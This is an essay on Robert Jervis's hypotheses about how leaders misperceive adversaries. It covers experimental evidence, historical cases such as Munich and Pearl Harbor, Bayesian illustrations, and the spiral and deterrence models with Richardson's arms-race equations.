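# Jervis's Hypotheses on Misperception and How Leaders Misread Adversaries

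## Jervis's question and how expectations shape what leaders see

Governments decide how to treat one another partly by predicting each other's actions, and these predictions are often wrong. A misperception is a mistaken belief about another actor's intentions, abilities or likely reactions. It may lead a government to arm against a neighbour that wants only to be left alone, or to trust one that is preparing an attack. Robert Jervis (1940–2021), an American political scientist who taught for many years at Columbia University, spent much of his career studying such errors.

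Jervis (1968) opened the subject with *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a research note in *World Politics*. He observed that diplomatic historians had discussed misperception event by event, while students of international relations had mostly ignored it. He proposed fourteen hypotheses about how states misjudge one another, then expanded them into a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. A new edition in 2017 added a long preface on the psychology of the intervening forty years, according to a review on The Cove, an Australian Army website. A collection of Jervis's essays, *How Statesmen Think*, came out the same year. Christensen (2026), in *Robert Jervis’s Contradictory Contributions to International Relations Theory*, takes that title as the question behind six decades of Jervis's work.

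Jervis used "intention" broadly to mean how a state would act across a range of future situations. It need not be a fixed plan, and a government may not know how it would behave in a crisis that has not yet come. This makes misperception harder to prove, because when a government is undecided, there is no settled fact for observers to get right or wrong. Jervis noted this problem but set it aside. An "image" is one actor's settled picture of another, which the first actor uses to interpret new information.

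### Fitting facts to beliefs

Hypothesis 1 is that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into the theories and images they already have, a process called assimilation. Their beliefs influence both what they notice and how they interpret it. Under Hypothesis 1a, this tendency is stronger when the data are more ambiguous and when the actor is more confident in the theory. Foreign policy often meets both conditions, since evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous and officials who have watched a rival for years are usually confident in their view of it.

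Jervis drew experimental support from a study of playing cards. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) tested 28 students from Harvard and Radcliffe using a tachistoscope, a device that shows an image for a precisely timed moment. Each student saw five cards, one at a time. Between one and four were trick cards with the colour of the suit reversed, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. The device showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, three times for 50, and so on up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. After each showing, students reported everything they had seen.

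On average the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114, about four times as long. By 350 milliseconds they had identified every normal card, but even at a full second they failed to identify about one trick card in ten. Their mistakes are more informative than the delay. All but one of the students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one at some point, and might quite confidently call a red six of spades "the six of spades" or "the six of hearts". Half of them saw the red spades and clubs as a mix of red and black, and reported purple, rusty black, or a black card under red light.

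Students recognised trick cards faster after seeing others. Those who met a trick card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, and those who had already seen normal cards needed 420. After one trick card, students needed 230 milliseconds to recognise the next, and after two or three they needed 84. Bruner and Postman conceded that their design could not cleanly separate the effect of a new expectation from that of practice at the task, though practice on normal cards alone brought no improvement.

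It is unclear how strongly the playing-card experiment supports Jervis's argument. Horner and Tung (2011) re-examined the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* and judged their findings inconsistent with the idea that people resist incongruity. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science project, records the outcome as mixed and lists no other attempt. Hypothesis 1 could still hold, because it requires only that expectations shape recognition, whether or not people resist the unexpected. A larger problem is generalising from individuals who see a card for a tenth of a second to a cabinet that reads diplomatic cables for months. Jervis warned that states are not individuals and that scholars should take great care when applying the findings of psychology to organisations.

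### Closing too early

In Hypothesis 2, Jervis argued that scholars and decision-makers more often hold an established view too long than drop it too soon. Part of the cause is premature closure, or settling on an interpretation after too little evidence and then holding to it. Politicians often have to settle early because they have to act, but the students in the card experiment did the same without that pressure. One called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. In six instances, a student repeated a wrong answer through more than 50 flashes and never got the card right. A heart's outline is similar enough to a spade's that each flash seemed to confirm the first guess.

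Jervis also cited experiments by the psychologist Charles Dailey on how people come to understand a stranger. People who judged early found later facts harder to take in, probably because they mistook their own inferences for facts.

The historical evidence for Hypothesis 2 is less rigorous. Jervis appealed to "many cases" without counting them, and the cases historians study most closely are disasters, where it is easy to find someone's stubbornness afterwards. Leaders who abandoned a sound view too quickly may be harder to find.

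Jervis's Hypothesis 3 is that an actor can more easily absorb facts that contradict its image of another if they arrive one at a time than if they arrive together. A single contradictory report can be overlooked, dismissed or treated as an exception, but ten on the same morning expose the contradiction and make a real change of mind more likely. Jervis offered no experiment to support this hypothesis. If it is right, a rival that changes policy in small steps will be misread for longer than one that changes all at once, whether it is moving toward conciliation or encroachment.

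### Where expectations come from

Under Hypothesis 4, errors are also hardest to correct when the actor lacks the relevant concept altogether, because correction then takes the most mental reorganisation. China in the mid-nineteenth century had no concept that matched the Western states it was encountering, and it learned slowly. Correction is somewhat easier when the actor knows the concept but thinks it describes nothing real. Communist and Western leaders, for example, each knew how the other side explained its own political system but did not believe the explanation. Correction is easiest when the actor accepts the concept and merely doubts that it applies to the case at hand. The British and French of the 1930s knew that a Napoleon was possible but did not think they were facing one. Jervis added that learning is not always slowest where the concept is missing, because a wholly unfamiliar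 situation can produce blunders so gross that the actor soon realises something is wrong.

People draw their concepts partly from their own country's politics and partly from their work. In one study that Jervis cited, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave business executives identical data about a hypothetical company and asked what would be best for the firm as a whole. Their answers heavily reflected their own departments. In another study, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis was careful not to call the advanced students more or less accurate. Training had made them readier to see violence, and whether that helps depends on how much violence there is.

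International history is the other main source, and Jervis's best-known example of it is Munich. At the Munich conference of September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Six months later German troops occupied Prague, and "Munich" became shorthand for the folly of giving way to an aggressor. Jervis objected that Hitler's career does not change the probability that some other state, decades later, is an aggressor whom others must meet with force, yet it made leaders much readier to read ambiguous evidence that way. His claim is slightly too strong, because one more case of unlimited ambition is some evidence, though only a little, of how often such cases occur.

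Analogies of this kind often come to mind before any careful analysis. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought at once of Japan's invasion of Manchuria. Jervis pointed out that he could have thought of other precedents, such as European wars of the previous century in which the United States had no stake. Jervis suggested that leaders recall an event more readily if it was recent, if it had large consequences for their own country, and if they took part in it, above all if it proved them right against critics. Anthony Eden left the British government over his views in the 1930s, and events later proved him right. That probably made him more inclined, as prime minister, to see Egypt's President Nasser as another Hitler. Jervis reversed Santayana's maxim, writing that "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes." Many of the appeasers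 had themselves been applying a lesson from the First World War, which they believed misunderstanding had caused and patient diplomacy could have prevented.

### When assimilation is reasonable

Jervis argued at length that interpreting evidence to fit existing beliefs can be reasonable. No theory accounts for every fact, and a scientist who gave up a well-supported theory at each anomaly would get nowhere. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved, assumed the observation was faulty, and so missed discovering Neptune. Jervis did not condemn him, because most such anomalies really are mistakes. Leaders judging a rival face the same problem, and the rival may also be trying to deceive them. The psychologist Charles Osgood had treated Westerners' distrust of whatever Moscow praised as a symptom of muddled thinking. Jervis thought the distrust was perfectly logical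 for anyone who believed the Soviet Union was aggressive, which was the point in dispute during the Cold War.

Jervis drew a comparison with eyesight. To a person using one eye, a nearby golf ball, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can all cast the same image on the retina. Nobody would call it a distortion if that person guessed the wrong ball. Such ambiguity is rare in vision but common in diplomacy, where people can study the same evidence long and honestly and still disagree.

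Jervis's hardest case is the contrast between Winston Churchill, who saw Hitler as a menace early, and Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease him. Jervis found that both men fitted ambiguous information to a fixed hypothesis, and that Churchill's happened to be correct. This contradicts the usual account, in which Churchill looked at the facts and Chamberlain ignored them. Churchill did not consider whether the appeasers' explanation fitted each Nazi action better than his own. Two ambassadors in Berlin in 1939 also selected their evidence in much the same way as each other, though Robert Coulondre of France foresaw a pact between Germany and the Soviet Union and Britain's Nevile Henderson misjudged the Nazis. Jervis did allow that the appeasers' view had an emotional element that their opponents' view lacked, to the extent that a dread of war influenced how they read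 Hitler.

If Churchill and Chamberlain both assimilated new information to their existing beliefs, Hypothesis 1 cannot explain why one was right and the other wrong. The explanation has to come from what each man believed beforehand, but the evidence on this is limited. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper attributed Chamberlain's misjudgment to his provincial business background, but Jervis pointed to research by Donald Lammers showing that many prominent Britons of the 1930s did not fit the pattern.

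### Consistency, commitment and wishful thinking

The 1976 book separates two kinds of consistency that the article had begun to distinguish. Rational consistency is the normal process of fitting facts to well-founded beliefs. Irrational consistency occurs when logically unconnected considerations all favour the same choice. The article's example is Finland in the winter of 1939, when Moscow was demanding a military base on Finnish territory. Finns who thought granting the base would be disastrous also thought the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought the concession bearable expected the Soviets to fight. The harm a base would do has little bearing on whether Moscow was bluffing, yet Finns matched their opinions on the two questions, which spared them a painful choice. According to The Cove's summary of the book, governments that think this way pursue too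 many objectives at once and may reach none.

The book draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance to explain changes of attitude. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they have done. Leaders who have made a hard decision tend to play down the merits of the option they rejected and the drawbacks of the one they chose. They may come to treat heavy losses already suffered as a reason to carry on. This commitment can keep a policy unchanged long after the reasons for it have weakened. It can also distort the lessons leaders draw from failure. After the defeat at Gallipoli in 1915, the British concluded that landings from the sea were unlikely to succeed, while the Americans, who had not been there, saw what new doctrine and technology could do and developed the methods they later used against Japan.

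Jervis was sceptical of wishful thinking, the most popular explanation for misperception. In April 1961 the United States backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles and badly misjudged the political mood on the island. Jervis thought this error was better explained by American officials' beliefs than by their hopes. They believed that Communist governments are unpopular, and they expected Cubans to behave accordingly. Where hopes and expectations conflict, he argued, expectations usually win. In the 1960s, American officials would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they read ambiguous signs as evidence that it was not.

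Jervis later backed away from part of this argument. In *Psychology and Security*, looking back on his career, he wrote that his 1976 book had followed a psychology that left out emotion, which he called a blinkered view of life. He said he had tried to force a purely cognitive explanation onto people's need to avoid painful choices between things they value. His later example was the Bush administration before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials who felt strongly threatened could not bring themselves to see that an occupation would probably be long and costly, because doing so would have weakened the case for a war they thought necessary.

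### Evidence that fits more than one theory

Hypothesis 14, the last and the most useful for weighing evidence, is that actors tend not to notice that evidence consistent with their own theory may also be consistent with others. In April 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German warships moving toward Norway. They expected the ships to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. The ships were actually an invasion fleet, which would have started on the same course as ships bound for the Atlantic.

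The British and Norwegians lacked diagnostic evidence, which is evidence much more likely under one explanation than under its rival. Hitler's demands up to 1938 were for areas where ethnic Germans lived, so they fitted both unlimited ambition and a limited wish to unite all Germans. The seizure of the Czech lands in March 1939 fitted only unlimited ambition, and it persuaded the appeasers that they had to stop him. Jervis wondered what would have happened if Hitler had left Czechoslovakia alone for a while and turned to Poland with demands like those he eventually made that summer. Both explanations would still have predicted the same conduct, and the misreading could have continued.

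Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to measure the mistake. In an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a rival is 80% likely to be hostile, which is odds of 4 to 1. The rival then buys new weapons. A hostile state would do this with probability 0.9, and a state worried only about its own safety would do it with probability 0.8. The observer should multiply the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which gives 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. An observer who wrongly thinks a hostile state is three times as likely to make the purchase would multiply by 3 instead and get 12 to 1, or about 92%.

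| Arms purchases seen | Belief in hostility, correct ratio (1.125) | Belief in hostility, inflated ratio (3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 3 | 85% | 99% |

After treating three purchases as separate pieces of evidence, the second observer is almost certain that the state is hostile, even though the purchases barely distinguish the two explanations. A decision not to buy would have been more informative, because a hostile state forgoes the purchase with probability 0.1 and a worried one with probability 0.2. A single such decision should halve the odds of hostility and bring the belief down to 67%.

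Confidence can also build on itself when what an observer already thinks affects how they weigh new evidence. *First Impressions Matter*, a formal model of confirmatory bias, describes a teacher who begins with no view on which of two pupils is cleverer. Once a few early signals favour one pupil, the teacher misreads some later signals as favouring that pupil too. With some exceptions, the teacher ends up more confident than the evidence warrants.

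Survey experiments on real foreign policy show a related pattern. *The Price of Peace* tested how Americans responded to costly signals, concessions that give up too much for a state to make unless it means them, in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It found that the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so the signals polarized opinion. The participants were ordinary citizens, but political scientists overstate how differently political elites and the general public make decisions, according to Kertzer's (2022) *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, which compared 162 pairs of experimental results from the two groups.

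Leaders rarely judge an adversary alone, however. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) report a large experiment on how groups assess an adversary's resolve, its willingness to stand firm. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information. This is close to what premature closure would predict, with the first impression outweighing later signals. But smaller revisions do not by themselves prove that groups are closed-minded, because a signal should move an already high estimate less. A signal that should raise a belief from 50% to 75% should raise one that starts at 80% only to 92%.

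In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022) report three earlier group experiments relevant to whether advisers will correct a leader's errors. They tested several biases that push people toward confrontation and found groups just as prone to them as individuals, whether or not the group had a leader. Diverse groups did about as badly as homogeneous ones, with a slightly higher risk of dissension.

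## How leaders misread a rival's hostility, unity and motives

A leader's existing beliefs can distort the evidence about a rival, but misreading often starts earlier, when a message means one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. Hypothesis 5 is that misunderstanding is likely when the two sides have different concerns and different information. People interpret what they hear in light of whatever is on their minds, which psychologists call the evoked set. As Jervis put it, dark streets look different on the walk home from a spy film than after a comedy. Such misunderstandings can happen even when nobody is lying, and they are worse when each side assumes that the other knows what it knows.

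The main example comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack, Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack on American territory from outside. Short thought it meant sabotage, and officials in Washington did not realise how much that danger preoccupied his command. They also wrongly believed that he had received the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages, which indicated that a surprise attack was a real possibility. Rival governments have even more room to misunderstand each other than these two parts of one army did.

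Secrecy creates similar gaps in understanding. The American official Roger Hilsman observed that colleagues who knew about the U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union could make better sense of some Soviet statements than those who did not. Jervis added that this knowledge could also mislead them, because the Soviet official who sent a message might not have known about the flights.

Hypothesis 6 is that people who have spent a long time on a plan tend to think others will understand its message. Hypothesis 7 is that actors often fail to realise that an action meant to convey a message has not turned out as planned. George Quester's study of bombing in the Second World War illustrates both. For the first eighteen months Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to limit the targets they bombed. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack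 on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side understood them. Both also bombed less accurately than they thought, so neither knew what its bombs had done.

Subordinates can also undermine a government's message. In the late 1880s Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each could believe that the other was answering friendliness with hostility.

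### Hostility and caution

Hypothesis 8 is that decision-makers tend, overall, to see other states as more hostile than they are. Jervis based this on his impression that more leaders in history have wrongly feared a major hostile act than have been lulled by an aggressor. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, for example, most European statesmen thought Bismarck was planning further aggression, when his main goal was to protect what Germany had won. One reason is that some officials see it as their job to suspect everyone. Leaders also think it is safer to treat a state as hostile when they are unsure of its intentions. And people who do not see themselves as a threat find it hard to believe that anyone is afraid of them.

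Threats are also easier to notice than restraint, as Jervis (1988) argued in *War and Misperception*. Crises, occupations and new weapons attract attention, while a decision not to build a weapon attracts little. American leaders drew few conclusions from Moscow's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. Leaders may even mistake an attempt to cooperate for a threat. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Brezhnev may have thought he was honouring an agreement to consult when peace was in danger, but the Americans heard a threat. When war came that autumn, they complained that Moscow had not warned them.

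A government can arm against a peaceful neighbour without having misjudged it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing to prepare for a hostile rival does 100 units of harm and a needless arms cycle with a peaceful one does 10. If p is the probability that the rival is hostile, the expected harm is 100p from doing nothing and 10(1 − p) from arming. Arming does less expected harm once p passes 10/110, or about 9%. If the needless cycle does 15 units of harm, the threshold is 15/115, or about 13%. A government that correctly puts the chance of hostility at 20% should arm in either case, even though four in five such rivals turn out to be peaceful.

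A government can arm against mostly peaceful rivals without overestimating their hostility, which is a problem for the historical case for Hypothesis 8. Imagine 100 rivals, each with a 10% chance of being hostile. A government that arms whenever the chance of hostility exceeds 9% will arm against all of them, and about 90 will prove peaceful. A historian who counts mistakes by their results will find about 90 overestimates of hostility and no underestimates, even though the government estimated the chance correctly. Jervis made the related point in 1968 that leaders who tried to correct for excessive suspicion would not necessarily serve their own values better.

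The main objection to the calculation is that it treats the rival's intentions as fixed. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, made the same assumption when he argued for building up American arms if Soviet intentions were in doubt. If the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. Jervis used this argument as an example of failing to see that defensive measures can frighten others. Suppose arming has one chance in five of frightening a peaceful rival into a war, with a loss of 100. The average loss from a needless arms cycle is then 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, and the threshold rises to 30/130, or about 23%. The government with the 20% estimate should now choose not to arm. Its view of the rival's present intentions was correct, but it needed a better idea of how the rival would react.

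### Seeing too much unity

Jervis's Hypothesis 9 is that actors see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Officials know that their own government's policies result from bargaining, misunderstanding and half-followed orders. They rarely see this inside a foreign government, so they look for a single purpose behind its policies, though they know that such an explanation would not fit their own decisions. Jervis found the same habit in domestic politics, where Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined than their own.

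The 1976 book has a chapter on the error of seeing a rival's actions as parts of a single plan. A passage quoted on Yuqi's wiki, a reader's notes on the book, connects this error with a drive to squeeze complex and unrelated events into a coherent pattern. The error can make a divided government look devious. If a rival's navy provokes an incident the same week its diplomats propose talks, an observer who assumes a single plan may conclude that the talks are a trick. An observer who always blamed subordinates would make the opposite error and excuse provocations that the leader had ordered.

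Hypothesis 10 is that a state tends to mistake the position of another state's foreign ministry for that of the whole government, because it gets most of its information about the other state's policy from that ministry. In 1918, Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia with British and French agreement but without waiting for American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, one of the minority of Japanese leaders who favoured this.

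Relying on diplomats made Japan look bolder than it was, but it could also hide aggression. German diplomats in the 1930s were often unaware of Hitler's plans or unsympathetic to them, and they misled the foreign governments that depended on them. Germany and Japan sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive others more effectively.

### Influence and self-image

Hypothesis 11 is that actors overestimate their own part in another state's behaviour when it does what they want, but usually attribute the behaviour to the state's internal motives when they dislike it. If an act hurts them, they tend to think it was meant to. George Kennan described how American representatives in revolutionary Russia protested against several Bolshevik decisions and, when the Bolsheviks changed course, felt that their influence was largely responsible. The belief was flattering, and they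 knew far more about their own efforts than about anything else that had affected the decision. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, an exam guide, the 1976 book extends the point to a tendency to exaggerate one's own place in other states' policies.

According to the second half of Hypothesis 11, leaders usually attribute a rival's unwelcome behavior to causes inside the rival state. This can keep them from seeing their own state's responsibility for it. Usually they fail to see that the rival is acting out of fear of them, but they can miss other causes too. In Jervis's example, Neville Chamberlain did not see that Hitler was acting partly on a belief that the British were weak.

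Hypothesis 12 is that actors who are not hiding their intentions assume that others can see them. In 1950, as American troops in Korea advanced toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain it. India understood China's point of view in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, Indian leaders considered the attack unprovoked and decided that future cooperation was impossible.

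Friendly governments also misread each other in this way. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis described how President Theodore Roosevelt portrayed the American dispute with Japan as tense in 1907–08 to get Britain to restrain Japan. British officials thought Washington, not Tokyo, needed the warning. The senior official at the Foreign Office considered it fortunate that Roosevelt was dealing with "such cool-headed people as the Japanese", and Britain became less willing to help. Jervis thought every government should have an office that reconstructs how its adversaries see the world, and noted that Britain had tried this with some success during the Second World War.

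Leaders may resist such an exercise because the results are unflattering. The historian Raymond Sontag argued that relations between Britain and Germany worsened before 1914 partly because the British did not like to think of themselves as selfish and the Germans did not like to think of themselves as aggressive. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, suggested that to a foreigner reading the British press the empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe" that screamed whenever anyone came near, but few of his compatriots could believe it.

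According to Hypothesis 13, actors find it harder still to see that an issue vital to them may not matter to others. In 1918 this helped keep the Allies and the new Bolshevik government from understanding each other. The Allies were so absorbed in their war with Germany that they could hardly imagine anyone caring more about a different struggle. Leaders can also underestimate how much an issue matters to the other side, as American officials did throughout the 1960s with North Vietnam's desire for reunification. They worked hard to make their threat of a long and punishing war credible, but the difficulty was that the North would rather fight such a war than concede.

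### Why misperception is hard to prove

The appeasers' misreading of Hitler is the best-known case in which leaders saw too little hostility. Jervis wrote in 1988 that the appeasers' opponents were also wrong, because they thought Hitler could be stopped without a war. Britain in the 1930s and Israel before the 1973 war made a less familiar mistake, which runs against Hypothesis 12. The British thought German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement, and the Israelis thought Egypt feared attack. Both had considered how the other side might see them, but the fear they attributed to it did not explain its behaviour.

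Aggressors also misjudge their opponents. Many of Japan's leaders in 1941 expected the United States to fight a limited war and then settle. Hitler's expectations in 1939 are less clear. Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* that Hitler expected Britain and France to fight that September but doubted they would continue once Poland was defeated. In *War and Misperception* he wrote that Hitler had doubted over the summer whether Britain would fight at all. Hitler may have changed his mind in between, but historians have to reconstruct such beliefs from conflicting evidence, including statements leaders made for effect.

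Comparing the belief with reality is harder still, because a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even when every record is open. In 1968 Jervis cited research that found British Foreign Office officials had overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War. Twenty years later he wrote that nobody could yet be sure whether the British view had been wrong. A leader who thinks another state is probably aggressive is not proved wrong if it turns out to be peaceful, just as a forecast that gives an event a 90 percent chance can be sound even if the event doesn't happen.

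Scholars must also decide whether to judge a belief by its accuracy or by the reasoning behind it. Like Churchill, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was right about Hitler early but may not have reasoned better than those who disagreed. His own explanation was that he "knew the Germans better".

The choice of cases introduces another bias, because historians and political scientists study wars more than peaceful relations. They therefore know little about how often states that get along perceive each other accurately. Jervis suspected that these states get along more because of routine and constraint than because they understand each other accurately. If he was right, misperception may be about as common in peace as before wars, and finding it before a war is weak evidence that it caused the war.

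Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, concluded that analysts must judge a belief's accuracy as of the date it began, or they will confuse the effects of a misperception with evidence about whether it existed. A state that overestimates an adversary's hostility may build up its arms and provoke a peaceful adversary into conflict, which makes the original fear seem justified to anyone who looks only at the outcome. A state that underestimates hostility may make conciliatory gestures that pacify an adversary who really was hostile.

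Even when it is proven that leaders misread a rival, the error may not have caused the war. Jervis argued that Britain and France would still have fought Hitler if they had understood him, only sooner and on better terms. He thought the misjudgments of intentions in July 1914 were probably not crucial, because Germany would probably have gone to war even against Russia, France and Britain together. He thought the mistaken belief in a short war mattered more, because the leaders would have preferred concessions to a general war if they had known the fighting would last four years. Levy added that a crisis can produce both the exaggerated fear and the decision to strike first, in which case the fear did not cause the war.

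Losing a war does not prove that a state misjudged its chances. Levy cited a count showing that states that started interstate wars since 1816 lost 30–35% of them, but some of those states may have understood the odds. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan attacked partly because it expected its military position to worsen.

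Misperception may still matter. The political scientist Arthur Stein argued that it creates conflict only in a narrow range of situations, but Levy replied that those situations might occur often.

### Experiments on threat

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher can fix the danger in advance. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually using nuclear weapons against them. Some were randomly assigned to lead a much more powerful country with a 90% chance of stopping the nuclear programme by attacking it, and others to lead a country of similar power with a 10% chance. The group leading the more powerful country rated the neighbour as more threatening (a regression coefficient of 0.25, p < .05) and was more willing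 to attack (0.26, p < .05), although strength might be expected to make people feel safer. The effect was stronger among people who already thought other countries had aggressive intentions toward China, which fits what Jervis said about assimilation.

A larger version in May 2024 had 1,434 participants in the United States and added a group that led a much weaker country. Leaders of the powerful country agreed more strongly than that group that the neighbour had aggressive intentions (by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, p < .01) and were much more supportive of an attack (by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, p < .001).

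One explanation is that power encourages people to rely on gut feeling. In the American experiment, participants with more power felt more urgency, were more confident in their judgment and were more willing to take military risks to avoid later losses. But some of this may have been ordinary calculation, because a person with a 90% chance of success has a better reason to act now than someone with a 5% chance, whatever their style of thinking.

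The participants were also members of the public responding to an imaginary crisis. Earlier experiments by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found that people in the stronger position saw less military threat. In contrast, a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite found that those who thought Russia's power was growing were more likely to regard the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This is only a correlation, and both opinions could come from a general outlook. Together, these results give Hypothesis 8 some support and suggest that the stronger side in a rivalry may be more prone to the error, but they do not show how often real governments make it.

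The usual remedy for the errors described in Hypotheses 11 to 13 is to try harder to see what the other side fears. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells 2024) tested whether trying is enough in a survey experiment with 839 Americans. Half rated how far nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, explained their own concern about either climate change or illegal immigration. The other half estimated how people worried about the issue would answer. An estimate counted as accurate if it fell within the plausible range of worried people's own answers. Landau-Wells also simulated 500 sets of random answers to measure how accurate guessing would be.

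Participants who themselves considered the issue dangerous were accurate 80% of the time on immigration and 86% on climate change. Those who did not were accurate 60% and 59% of the time, which was no better than chance. They had apparently made an effort, because their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones, but they imagined the worried people incorrectly. Party and ideology did not account for the difference. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly improve accuracy.

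The task was easier than a diplomat's in some ways. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and many answers counted as right because worried people disagreed with each other. But a diplomat may know a great deal about the particular leader. Landau-Wells called the findings provisional, but if they do apply to governments, they are discouraging about the problem Hypothesis 12 describes. Leaders who are sure that their own country threatens nobody do not share their rival's belief in the danger, and people in this experiment who did not share the worry did no better than chance.

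## The spiral model and the deterrence model

In the spiral model, states that want safety provoke one another into conflict by arming and making threats. Each government believes it poses no danger to others, so it can easily mistake the other's fear for hostility. The rival deterrence model attributes conflict to an aggressor who doubts that others will resist.

Jervis's 1968 article criticised the leading supporters of the spiral model, though he wrote so much about misperception that readers can easily take him for one of them. He named Charles Osgood and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and, to a lesser extent, the economist Kenneth Boulding and the political scientist J. David Singer, who had all analysed the Cold War as a spiral of misperception. He complained that they explained few historical cases well and ignored the many in which the use of power had not been self-defeating. His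 main objection was that they assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was a status quo state, one that mainly wanted to keep what it had, and that it acted aggressively out of fear of the West. Jervis concluded that the spiral theorists and the advocates of deterrence differed over what the Soviet Union wanted, and not really over morality, method or the general nature of international politics.

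The 1976 book compares the two models at length. Jervis (2020), in *How I Got Here*, recalled that he had begun this work with "a strong bias toward deterrence" but became more sympathetic to the spiral model because of theory, the study of perception and a wide range of historical cases. He still described his conclusions about the Cold War as fluid.

### How a spiral works

No authority above states can enforce the promises they make to each other. Jervis (1978) explained the consequences in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Although they all prefer the stag, a hunter who is unsure the others will stay will chase a rabbit instead, and voicing that doubt gives the others more reason to leave. States also worry that a neighbour that is content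 today may have new leaders or new ambitions later.

Planners can overlook the cooperative outcome. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson of the British army compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

A state that arms for protection faces the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Householders, by contrast, can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet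 would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but thought the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the British navy.

The alarmed neighbour arms in turn, and the first state has to decide why. Leaders tend to think their peaceful intentions are obvious (Hypothesis 12) and to blame unwelcome behaviour on the other side's motives (Hypothesis 11), so they are more likely to conclude that the neighbour is hostile than that they have frightened it. They arm further, which gives the neighbour more reason to be suspicious. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the 1976 book, lists other reasons for the same error. Flattering schoolbook histories leave people unaware of the injuries their country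 has done to others. Leaders may also believe that threatened states usually give way, and so treat resistance as a sign that the threat was too mild.

### Richardson's equations

The spiral theorists drew on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist who described an arms race with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The two states' levels of arms are x and y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if neither had any weapons. When all six parameters are positive, the race settles only if ab > kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Otherwise both arsenals grow without limit.

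An invented example shows how much a misperception can matter. Let a, b, g and h equal 1, and let k and l equal 0.8. Each side stops adding arms when its level is 1 plus 0.8 times the other's, so both settle at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If each side overestimates the other's arms by 20%, it reacts as though its coefficient were 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and both settle at 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25.

| Each side's overestimate of the other's arms | Effective k and l | Level at which arms settle |
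|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 25% | 1.00 | They grow without limit |
| 50% | 1.20 | They grow without limit |

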